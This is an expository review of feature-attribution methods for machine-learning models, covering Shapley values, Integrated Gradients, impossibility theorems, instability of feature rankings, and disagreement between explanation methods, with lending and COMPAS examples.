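The marginal version, also called interventional, fills in the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones. The conditional version averages only over cases that match the known features. The two agree when the features are independent. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the marginal version as $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the average of feature $i$.

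When features are correlated, versions of the Shapley value can differ sharply. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the example of a model that returns $y^2$ and ignores its other feature, $x$. Nearly all the data consists of the pairs $(x, y) = (1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ in equal numbers, and a tiny fraction is $(5, 5)$. The average prediction is about 2.5 and the prediction for $(5, 5)$ is 25, so a difference of about 22.5 has to be divided between the two features.

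| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ with nothing known | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $v$ with only $x = 5$ known | 2.5 | 25 |
| $v$ with only $y = 5$ known | 25 | 25 |
| $v$ with both known | 25 | 25 |
| Shapley value of $x$ | 0 | 11.25 |
| Shapley value of $y$ | 22.5 | 11.25 |

In this data, anyone who learns that $x$ is 5 can infer that $y$ is 5. The conditional version therefore gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses. The dummy axiom still holds for $v$, but it fails for $f$, the function the user cares about. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used three of its ten features, but the conditional version also credited the other seven.

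An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses applicants' sex could draw the wrong conclusion from such an attribution. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes an opposing view, that credit for correlated features is desirable because it can reveal proxies. If a model ignores race but relies on a postcode that predicts it, the conditional version can give race some credit. Both views are reasonable, but the auditor has to know which version produced the numbers. The name SHAP is not enough to identify the version. Kumar and colleagues note that Kernel SHAP in practice estimates the marginal version of values that Lundberg and Lee defined as conditional.

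Each version also has a technical weakness. The marginal version runs the model on off-distribution inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of data in which a third feature is always the product of the first two. Filling in the third feature at random creates rows that could never occur, and the model's output for those rows still affects the explanation.

The conditional version needs enough matching cases to average over. If a patient shares no exact measurement with any other patient, any one measurement identifies that patient, and every feature gets equal credit. Analysts can treat nearby values as matches, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for how near they should be.

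Redundant features are another problem for the conditional version. Suppose, as with the box, that $v$ is 0 until both width and height are known and 12 after that. If we add a column that repeats the height in different units, either column reveals the height. By Kumar and colleagues' formulas, width's share then rises from 6 to 8 and the two height columns get 2 each, even though the model's predictions have not changed.

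*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes dropping the symmetry axiom and averaging over only some orders of the features, such as those that put causes before their effects. A redundant copy then gets no credit if the analyst knows which feature it was copied from. Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on how much the analyst already knows about the causes.

### What makes Integrated Gradients unique

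Sundararajan and colleagues claimed a similar uniqueness for Integrated Gradients. They considered *path methods*, which add up gradients along a route from the reference to the input. In the box example, the attributions depend on the route. If width grows first, the box stays flat until its height grows, so height gets all 12 units. If height grows first, width gets all 12. The Shapley value averages the attributions from these two routes, while Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the reference to the input.

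"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues for integrated gradients in two steps. It states that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance, and then that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Later work found a gap in each step.

The claim about path methods relied on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project. That theorem assumes that greater demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that neural networks need not meet these assumptions, because a feature can lower a prediction. Without the assumptions, routes that double back also satisfy the axioms, and the theorem does not cover those routes. Lundstrom and colleagues fix the claim by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which says that if the prediction never falls as the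 features move from the reference towards the input, no feature may get a negative attribution. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are then the averages over routes that never double back, which include both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found the gap in the symmetry step. Symmetry restricts the route only when two features are equal at both the start and the end. The box's features end at 2 and 3, so symmetry would allow a curved route. Lerma and Lucas constructed a method that uses such routes and still preserves symmetry. They call the method artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line.

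Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) closed this gap with *affine scale invariance* in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. This axiom requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Any feature whose value differs between the baseline and the input can therefore be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These features then all have the same start and end values, so symmetry requires the path to be a straight line.

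This theorem still assumes a single route, and only that condition excludes the Shapley value, which also satisfies symmetry and scale invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that the Shapley value satisfies their axioms, and called the preference for either method "somewhat subjective". They were more worried about how much computation Shapley values require for images with thousands of pixels.

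Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove uniqueness without assuming a single route, but they need more specific axioms. One of their theorems starts from products of powers, for which Integrated Gradients divides credit in proportion to the exponents. Width appears twice in $x_1 \cdot x_1 \cdot x_2$, so it gets two thirds of the credit, or 8 out of 12. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ it would get 100/101 of the credit, while the Shapley value would still give each feature half, a split they call naive.

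Other axioms favour the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi list *demand monotonicity*, which requires that if raising a feature never lowers the prediction, raising it must never lower its attribution. For a loan applicant with two clean years and the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives income 4 points at an income of 40,000 euros. At 60,000 euros the score is the same, but income's attribution falls to 2.67. The single-reference Shapley value is 4 in both cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that one method is best for everything, and impossibility theorems give further reason to doubt it.

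The theorems for Integrated Gradients also require the model to be smooth enough. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that the function only needs to be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas show that this can fail, because such a function can climb from 0 to 1 while its slope is zero at almost every point. They prove completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, if the gradient exists at almost every point of the route. Common networks meet the first condition but can violate the second. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 1), the straight line from (0, 0) runs along a crease where the gradient does not exist, so Integrated Gradients is undefined.

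A small move across the crease, from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1), shifts all the credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients attributions change gradually with the input if the model's gradient does, but that this guarantee can fail for networks built from functions with such creases, which include most image networks.

### Five choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy, from July 2026, traces the differences between attribution methods to five choices:

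| Choice | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be unknown | Marginal or conditional Shapley values |
| Reference | What the prediction is compared with | An empty box or a flat square |
| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the input | The straight line of Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME's random combinations and their weights |
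| Conservation rule | Which quantity the layers of a network pass back without loss | The prediction itself in LRP, its difference from the reference in DeepLIFT |

Not every method involves all five. Integrated Gradients needs a reference and a path, for example, but no conservation rule. The choices determine which axioms a method satisfies, and Sarpong and Commey record the results for 25 methods and two borderline cases. These are their entries for the methods discussed so far, where "depends" means that the axiom holds only for some versions, models or settings:

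| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity (a) | Dummy | Implementation invariance | Symmetry | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, Kernel SHAP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | yes | depends | yes | yes |
| LRP | yes | depends | depends | depends | no | yes |
| Gradient | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
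| Gradient times input | depends | depends | yes | yes | no | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Occlusion | no | yes | depends | yes | yes | yes |
| LIME | depends | yes | depends | yes | no | yes |

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients have identical rows, so these six axioms cannot decide between 6 and 6 and 8 and 4.

Several entries are open to challenge. The $y^2$ example shows that the Shapley value's "yes" under dummy is wrong for the conditional version. The gradient's "no" under symmetry also looks like a mistake. If swapping two features never changes the model's output, the gradient is the same for both wherever their values are equal. Sarpong and Commey say that whether DeepLIFT satisfies implementation invariance depends on the architecture and on using the Rescale rule, but DeepLIFT violates it on the two equivalent networks above even with that rule.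 Sundararajan and colleagues say LIME does not guarantee sensitivity (a), because its altered inputs may all fall where the model is flat. This can happen when LIME samples nearby values, but not when it switches features between their actual and reference values.

The table also sometimes contradicts the original papers. The route in Guided Integrated Gradients depends on the model's gradients, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that the method loses symmetry. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) contains a lemma towards a proof that the method keeps symmetry. The lemma states that whenever two symmetric features have the same value on the route, the algorithm selects both or neither for the next step. Sarpong and Commey say the method satisfies linearity, but this is harder to defend because the sum of two models can have a different route from either one.

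### Are these the right axioms?

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they did not trust experiments. A strange experimental result may come from an unnatural test image, a badly behaved model or a bad attribution method, and they could not find a test that told these apart. Sarpong and Commey add that an axiom is a theorem about the method, so it holds on every dataset, while an experimental ranking might change from one dataset to the next. However, the theorems cover only exact attributions, which code usually approximates, and only models that meet their assumptions.

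Kumar and colleagues object that the axioms were made for sharing payoffs among players and have no clear meaning for explanation, though they do not dispute the mathematics. They mainly criticize additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games. They quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and argue that the sum of two games means little in itself.

Without additivity, the Shapley value would no longer be unique. A rule that gives nothing to features that add nothing and divides the total equally among the rest would also satisfy the remaining axioms. This rule would be useless for a linear model, because a feature with a huge effect would get no more than one with a tiny effect. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity prevents this, but they show that the Shapley value behaves the same way when a model multiplies independent features that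 each average zero. Each of the $d$ features then gets $f(x)/d$, whatever its value. If two such features have the values 100 and 0.1, their product is 10 and each gets 5.

Linearity has a natural meaning for some models. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention models that average the outputs of several others, as a random forest does with its decision trees. Under linearity, the forest's explanation is the average of its trees' explanations. This is a good argument for linearity in forests but a weaker one for a single network, and it does not favour the Shapley value over Integrated Gradients.

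Kumar and colleagues' other objection comes from research on how people explain things. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP values compare the prediction with the average prediction, but there may be no real case with an average prediction, and the person asking may have had a different comparison in mind. People also name only some of the causes. In an example that Kumar and colleagues borrow from philosophy, a beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, people name the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation was necessary. If the game assigns a value of 1 to long wings and 0 otherwise, the Shapley value is 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This matches how people rank the causes, but a third of the credit still goes to mutations that people would leave out.

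Shapley values can mislead people about what to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, on data where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with $x = 1$ gets the highest possible score, 2. The average score is 0, so the Shapley value of $x$ is +2, yet raising $x$ would lower the score.

The axioms still have some practical use despite these objections. A lender who wants the numbers in a refusal letter to add up to the applicant's score needs completeness, and can reject occlusion simply because it doesn't guarantee this. Choosing between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value is harder, because the lender must first decide whether a feature should get more credit when the formula squares it.

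## Do the guarantees answer the questions users ask?

An applicant who receives a list of attributions usually wants to know something the axioms do not cover, such as whether a higher income would raise the score. An auditor may want to know whether the score reacts to a certain feature at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for rich classes of models, no way of reading a complete and linear attribution, such as one from SHAP or Integrated Gradients, is guaranteed to answer such questions better than a random guess.

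### Opposite models with the same attribution

One feature is enough to show the problem. Let the reference input be 0 and the actual input 1, and take two models:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 2.5x & \text{if } x \le 0.8 \\ 6 - 5x & \text{if } x > 0.8 \end{cases}$$

The output of $f$ rises steadily with $x$, while the output of $g$ climbs to 2 at $x = 0.8$ and then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both models return 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature +1 in both. But if $x$ rises to 1.1, the prediction of $f$ goes up to 1.1 and that of $g$ drops to 0.5. A user who takes a positive attribution to mean "more of this would help" is therefore right about $f$ but wrong about $g$.

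The size of an attribution can also mislead. A third model might equal $x$ everywhere above 0.8 but return −3 at the reference. Its feature gets +4, although the model is identical to $f$ near the input. In all three cases, the attribution measures the change in output over the whole range from 0 to 1, while the user is asking what happens close to 1.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a statistical test. They fix an input $x$, a feature $j$ and a distance $\delta$, and consider two hypotheses about how the prediction responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ and the others stay put. Under $g^{(0)}$ the prediction might rise with the feature, and under $g^{(1)}$ it might fall. The user sees only the attribution $\Phi(f)$ and applies some rule $h$, which gives the probability of deciding for $g^{(1)}$. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

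$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \text{ behaves like } g^{(0)}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \text{ behaves like } g^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the chance of a correct answer for the least favourable model of the first kind, and sensitivity is the same for the second kind. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the attribution and picks $g^{(1)}$ with probability $q$ scores $1-q$ and $q$, which always add up to 1. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method and every rule,

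$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens},$$

so the total can never exceed that of the user who ignores the attribution.

The theorem assumes that the feature can take values more than $\delta$ away from its current one, and that the reference puts some probability on such values nearby. If the reference is a single input, that input must therefore lie outside the range the user is asking about. If the reference is the training data, one suitable example outside that range is enough. The proof covers continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values.

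The second assumption is that the class of models is rich enough to contain, for each hypothesis, the models that behave as the hypothesis describes within $\delta$ and follow straight lines outside. Sufficiently large neural networks made of ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, z)$, can reproduce any such piecewise linear function exactly. Linear models cannot, and their attributions do reveal how the prediction responds.

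The theorem also uses "linear" in a special sense. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, a linear method must give feature $j$ the same attribution it would give for $f_j$ alone. The usual linearity axiom implies this property when combined with dummy and completeness. Marginal SHAP has the property, but conditional SHAP does not, since it can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional SHAP to future work.

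The proof constructs models that a user cannot tell apart:

1. Choose any behaviour $g$ for the prediction within $\delta$ of the input, and any number $\phi$.
2. Build a model that uses only feature $j$, equals $g$ within $\delta$, and continues in straight lines outside.
3. Tilt one of the outer lines until the model's average over the reference equals $g(x_j) - \phi$. The first assumption ensures that tilting the line changes this average.
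4. By completeness, the attribution is the prediction minus that average, which is $\phi$.

Doing this for both hypotheses with the same $\phi$ gives two models with opposite behaviour and the same attributions. The rule returns $h(\phi)$ for both, so specificity is at most $1 - h(\phi)$ and sensitivity is at most $h(\phi)$.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. In *recourse*, a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome. In *spurious-feature detection*, someone checks whether a model's output depends on an irrelevant feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They also criticise Liu and colleagues (2021) for taking Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on the survival results. The theorem fits that case only loosely, because a trial either uses a rule or does not,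 but the warning against reading zero as "no effect" still applies.

### Are the misleading cases rare?

The theorem is about the least favourable model, and a network trained on real data may look nothing like it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied how attributions do on average. They took models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $n \ge 2$, drew $a$ from a standard normal distribution, and looked at the input $x = 1$. Suppose that over the reference distribution $x$ averages 0 and $x^n$ averages $m$, a number between 1/2 and 1. Then

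$$\text{attribution} = a(1-m) - 1, \qquad \text{slope at } 1 = na - 1.$$

The slope is positive when $a > 1/n$, which is at most 1/2, but the attribution is positive only when $a > 1/(1-m)$, which is more than 2. For any $a$ between these thresholds, the attribution has the wrong sign. A standard normal draw falls between 1/2 and 2 about 28.6% of the time. For example, with $n = 2$, $a = 1$ and reference values split equally between 0.8 and −0.8, the attribution is −0.64 although the slope is +1.

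The published result is that the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time. The proof relies on $x$ averaging 0, but the published result omits this condition. With $n = 2$ and a single reference input of 0.9, the sign is wrong only about 1% of the time. The error rate therefore depends heavily on the reference, even in this tiny class of models.

The same paper reports experiments on eight datasets, five of them tables (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three of them collections of small images. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks from different random seeds and sampled 20 test inputs. They found the right answers by moving one feature to 20 values within 10% of its range either way and running the network on each. The recourse task was to say whether raising or lowering the feature gave a higher average output.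 The spurious-feature task was to say whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of a larger set of such trials. To answer, they compared the attribution (its absolute value in the spurious-feature task) with a threshold, and they tried 40 thresholds.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed near chance in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because they too depend only on the model's behaviour near the input. On image data, every method was close to chance. For Integrated Gradients, a reference with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than one with every feature at zero, but both were often near chance.

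The image results are weaker evidence than the tabular results, because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature and tested ten sampled pixels at a time, whereas people read a heatmap by its regions. The tabular results are closer to real use, since a lender might well tell an applicant to work on the feature with the largest attribution. Most people would apply a threshold to the attributions, though other rules are possible.

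### Features that cannot affect the outcome

Some users want to know which facts were enough to settle a decision. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above every relevant one.

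Their example is a model with four yes/no features. It returns 1 if $x_4$ is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1, and otherwise it returns 0. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1) it returns 0. As long as the first three features are all 1, the output is 0 whatever $x_4$ is, and no smaller or different set guarantees this. The first three are therefore relevant and $x_4$ is not. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are:

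| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | yes | −0.12 each |
| $x_4$ | no | +0.17 |

The Shapley value for $x_4$ is correct. If we know nothing else about the input, learning that $x_4$ is 1 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and the Shapley value averages over such states of partial knowledge. It measures how much each feature moves the expected output, but the example shows that it doesn't always identify the features that determined the decision.

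Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such models exist for any number of features from four up. They assume yes/no features, equally likely inputs and exact Shapley values, and their conclusion depends on their definition of relevance. Someone interested in how $x_4$ affects other inputs could reasonably call $x_4$ important.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, measures how common the problem is among small models by checking all 65,536 functions of four yes/no features. In about 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. This happens in about 10% of the more than one million combinations of function and input. Every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one in only a little over 1,500 of those combinations.

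They also trained decision trees on six public datasets with six to ten yes/no features. The share of inputs with a misplaced irrelevant feature ranged from 3.1% to 59.4%. Misleading cases are therefore not rare in models small enough to check exhaustively, but the wide range makes the rate hard to guess for other models.

### What an explanation rules out

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers complete and linear attributions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) also considers other kinds of explanation and sets a much weaker requirement, that an explanation should at least rule something out, even if it doesn't answer any particular question.

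They start from what the user already knows about the model, expressed as a class $\mathcal{F}$ of possible functions. Once the user sees the prediction at an input $x_0$, only the functions that agree with it remain. Once the user also sees the explanation, only those that would have produced the same explanation remain:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} &= \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\} \\
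\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} &= \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : g \text{ gets the same explanation at } x_0\}
\end{aligned}$$

The explanation is *informative* if there is a positive probability that, on a random sample of other inputs, the second set can produce fewer patterns of predictions than the first. If it is uninformative, every pattern that was possible before the user saw the explanation is still possible afterwards.

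Günther and colleagues prove results for four kinds of explanation on tabular data. One of them, the *anchor*, gives a rule that describes a box around the input, such as "income below 30,000 and fewer than three clean years". It also gives the rule's precision, which is the share of cases in the box that get the same decision as the input.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
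| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions whose gradient is limited in size and in how fast it changes |
| SHAP, marginal version | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not always the nearest | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |
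| Nearest counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

Gradients fail because adding a tiny ripple to a linear function barely changes its predictions but can give it any slope at $x_0$. This also exposes a gap in the earlier paper by Bilodeau and colleagues, which states that for small enough changes, the gradient always separates models that react to a feature from those that do not. That is true for one model at a time, because how small the change must be depends on the model. A flat function and the curve $K(x-1)^2$ both have zero gradient at $x = 1$, but over any fixed distance from that point, a large enough $K$ makes the curve rise as steeply as one likes. The gradient's success on the tables must therefore come from the simplicity of those networks.

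SHAP fails for a different reason. Its values at $x_0$ depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample of inputs that share no feature value with $x_0$, using tiny boxes that exclude every input that does, and still have any average prediction. SHAP is uninformative even for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, where it isolates each feature's contribution exactly.

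The two informative exceptions in the table both describe a whole region of inputs. If a counterfactual is the nearest one, every input closer to the applicant's gets the same decision as the applicant. Software usually finds counterfactuals by a heuristic search that does not guarantee finding the nearest, so in practice the weaker result applies.

Günther and colleagues also prove that, for the classes in the table, any finite number of uninformative explanations remain uninformative together. For anchors, the proof assumes that the boxes do not overlap. The paper's standard of informativeness is strict, because an explanation counts as informative only if it excludes something with certainty. A user who sees a thousand similar explanations may have good statistical grounds for a conclusion that does not meet this standard. Günther and colleagues leave that case to future work, and accept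 that explanations can be useful hints for exploring data or debugging code.

The positive results support a common defence of attribution methods, that real models are simpler than the ones in the proofs. A lender knows how deep its decision trees are and could publish that limit with each explanation. An applicant who doesn't know the limit cannot draw the conclusions it would allow. Even with the limit, "informative" is a weak standard, because an explanation meets it by ruling out a single pattern. For trees of depth $K$, the proof uses a sample large enough to fill all $2^K$ leaves, so at depth 10 it takes about a thousand other inputs before the explanation is proven to exclude anything.

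### Rankings that change with retraining

Companies also use attributions to rank features for a model as a whole. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which practitioners average each feature's absolute SHAP values over the data and drop the features with small averages. If features are correlated, the ranking may change when the model is retrained.

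Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties of a ranking:

- It is *faithful* if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's own attributions do.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. This is a third meaning of the word.
- It is *complete* if it ranks every pair of features, without ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.

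No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of correlated features, different training runs yield models that rank the pair in opposite orders. Suppose income and rent rise together in a lender's data. With one random seed the model relies more on income, and with another it relies more on rent. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for the second model, so it is not faithful to that model, which relies more on rent.

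The result depends mostly on the assumption about opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues derive this assumption for features that are interchangeable in the data, if the training procedure treats them alike. They then claim that the result can be avoided only if the correlation is zero, training always produces the same model, or the procedure favours certain features. There is at least one other exception. If income predicts repayment clearly better than rent does, every well-trained model may rank income first, however strongly the two are correlated.

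Even so, opposite orders are common in practice. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They also show that two interchangeable features switch order between two training runs half the time.

They propose training many models and averaging the attributions, which produces ties between interchangeable features. They report that fewer than 1% of rankings flip when 25 or more models are averaged. The average works well for someone who wants to know which features generally matter to models trained on this data. It is less useful to a refused applicant, whose score came from one model that may have relied on rent.

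### Asking the model directly

A user who can state the question precisely often does not need an attribution. To find out whether more income would help the refused applicant, the lender can run the model at several higher incomes and see that it returns 8 points each time. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct querying and prove that it works for spurious features given a known limit $L$ on how fast the prediction can change.

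For a single feature, the reasoning is short. Suppose that somewhere within a distance $\delta$ above the current value, the prediction differs from the current one by at least $\varepsilon$. Since it cannot change faster than $L$, it must differ at least slightly over a stretch of length $\varepsilon/L$ or more. A random query in that range therefore finds a difference with probability at least $\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, and the chance that $n$ queries all miss it is at most

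$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, eleven queries detect the effect more than 90% of the time and never produce a false positive. The impossibility proof for SHAP and Integrated Gradients still holds under the same limit on how fast the model's output can change.

The number of model runs required grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs to reach 90%. For a watermark of several hundred pixels, this guarantee is unattainable in practice without further knowledge of the model. Direct querying also does little to help an engineer who has no precise question yet and wants to know where to look.

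For lending decisions, the question is usually clear and involves few features. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) proposes scoring each feature by the probability that a person could reach the desired outcome by changing that feature alone. For the refused applicant, income scores 0, because no income is enough to reach 10 points with two clean years. If the lender treats waits of one to twelve whole months as equally likely, clean years score 7/12, because the seven waits of six months or more all succeed.

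These scores require someone to specify, for every feature, which changes the lender considers possible, but they identify applicants who cannot change the decision by changing any single feature. In a study of lending data, Cheon and colleagues found that the standard practice of listing the features with the largest SHAP or LIME values gave some of these applicants reasons for refusal that they could do nothing about.

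## Why do methods disagree about the same prediction?

Two explainability methods can give the same refused applicant different lists of reasons. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem and measured how common it is.

Krishna and colleagues began by interviewing 25 data scientists at three American companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees were recruited through the companies' explainability groups, so the 84% applies to heavy users of these methods, not to data scientists in general.

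Nearly all of them (24) said the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values mean different things. They instead compared the top five to ten features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan denial, and another in which the same bankruptcy counted against the denial.

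### Measuring disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Let $T_a$ be the $k$ features with the largest attributions in explanation $a$, ignoring the sign, and let $r_a(i)$ be the rank of feature $i$. The two simplest measures are

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}, \qquad \text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_a \cap T_b : r_a(i) = r_b(i)\}|}{k}.$$

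Suppose one method ranks a loan applicant's features as income, clean years, age and rent, and another swaps the first two. The third column below shows the scores on the six measures if the signs match and $k = 3$. The last column shows the average scores that Krishna and colleagues found for LIME and Kernel SHAP on photographs.

| Measure | What it compares | Invented pair | LIME and Kernel SHAP, photographs |
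|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Which features are in the top $k$ | 1 | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | The same, with matching ranks | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | The same, with matching signs | 1 | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, with matching ranks and signs | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | The order of all chosen features, from −1 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | The share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.83 | 0.93 |

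Krishna and colleagues count a disagreement as non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any other measure is below 0.75. The invented pair therefore disagrees by two measures and agrees by four. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) confirmed on several datasets that the choice of measure affects how much disagreement is found.

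The main experiment compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Two of the four datasets were tables. One listed seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and their risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that American judges use. The other, German Credit, covered 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. The remaining two datasets contained news sentences and photographs. The models were typical of the time, including small neural networks and decision trees for the tables and a ResNet-18 network for the photographs. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for each method that more would hardly have changed the explanations, so sampling noise accounts for little of the disagreement they found.

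On the COMPAS network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly, and so did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But both methods in the first pair consistently disagreed with both in the second on every model.

The methods disagreed more on news sentences. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP nearly matched when they scored whole objects or regions, but the gradient methods, which score single pixels, barely agreed. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

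Sarpong and Commey say that Krishna and colleagues found a median rank correlation below 0.5, but Krishna and colleagues report no such median, and their figures vary too much across pairs of methods and datasets for a single number to be very useful. Later work has found the problem in other settings. In *Explainable News Summarization*, for example, Aswani and Shetty (2024) studied contradictory explanations of the same machine-written summary.

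### How practitioners settle a conflict

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions and asked which explanation they would rely on. The researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7.0%. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends".

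About a third of the reasons participants gave for choosing one method over another concerned the method's theory or publication date, with some participants preferring newer methods. Another third were based on intuition, because one explanation looked more sensible. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, which need not be faithful to the model. Another 23% of the reasons were that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data.

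Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they handle disagreements in their own work. Fourteen of the 25 had met the problem. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring fidelity or something similar. Their introduction gives this as 86% of the study's participants using ad hoc heuristics or being unsure what to do, but the 86% is 12 of the 14 who had met the problem.

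### Eight methods, one formula

Han and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the disagreement study, traced the conflicts to the way each method simplifies the model. Their proof that eight attribution methods all fit a linear model $g$ to the complex model $f$ starts from this formula:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big].$$

The random noise $\xi$ turns the input $x$ into a neighbouring input, and its distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ defines the *neighbourhood*. The *loss* $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch between $f$ and $g$. Squared error compares their outputs, while *gradient matching* compares their slopes:

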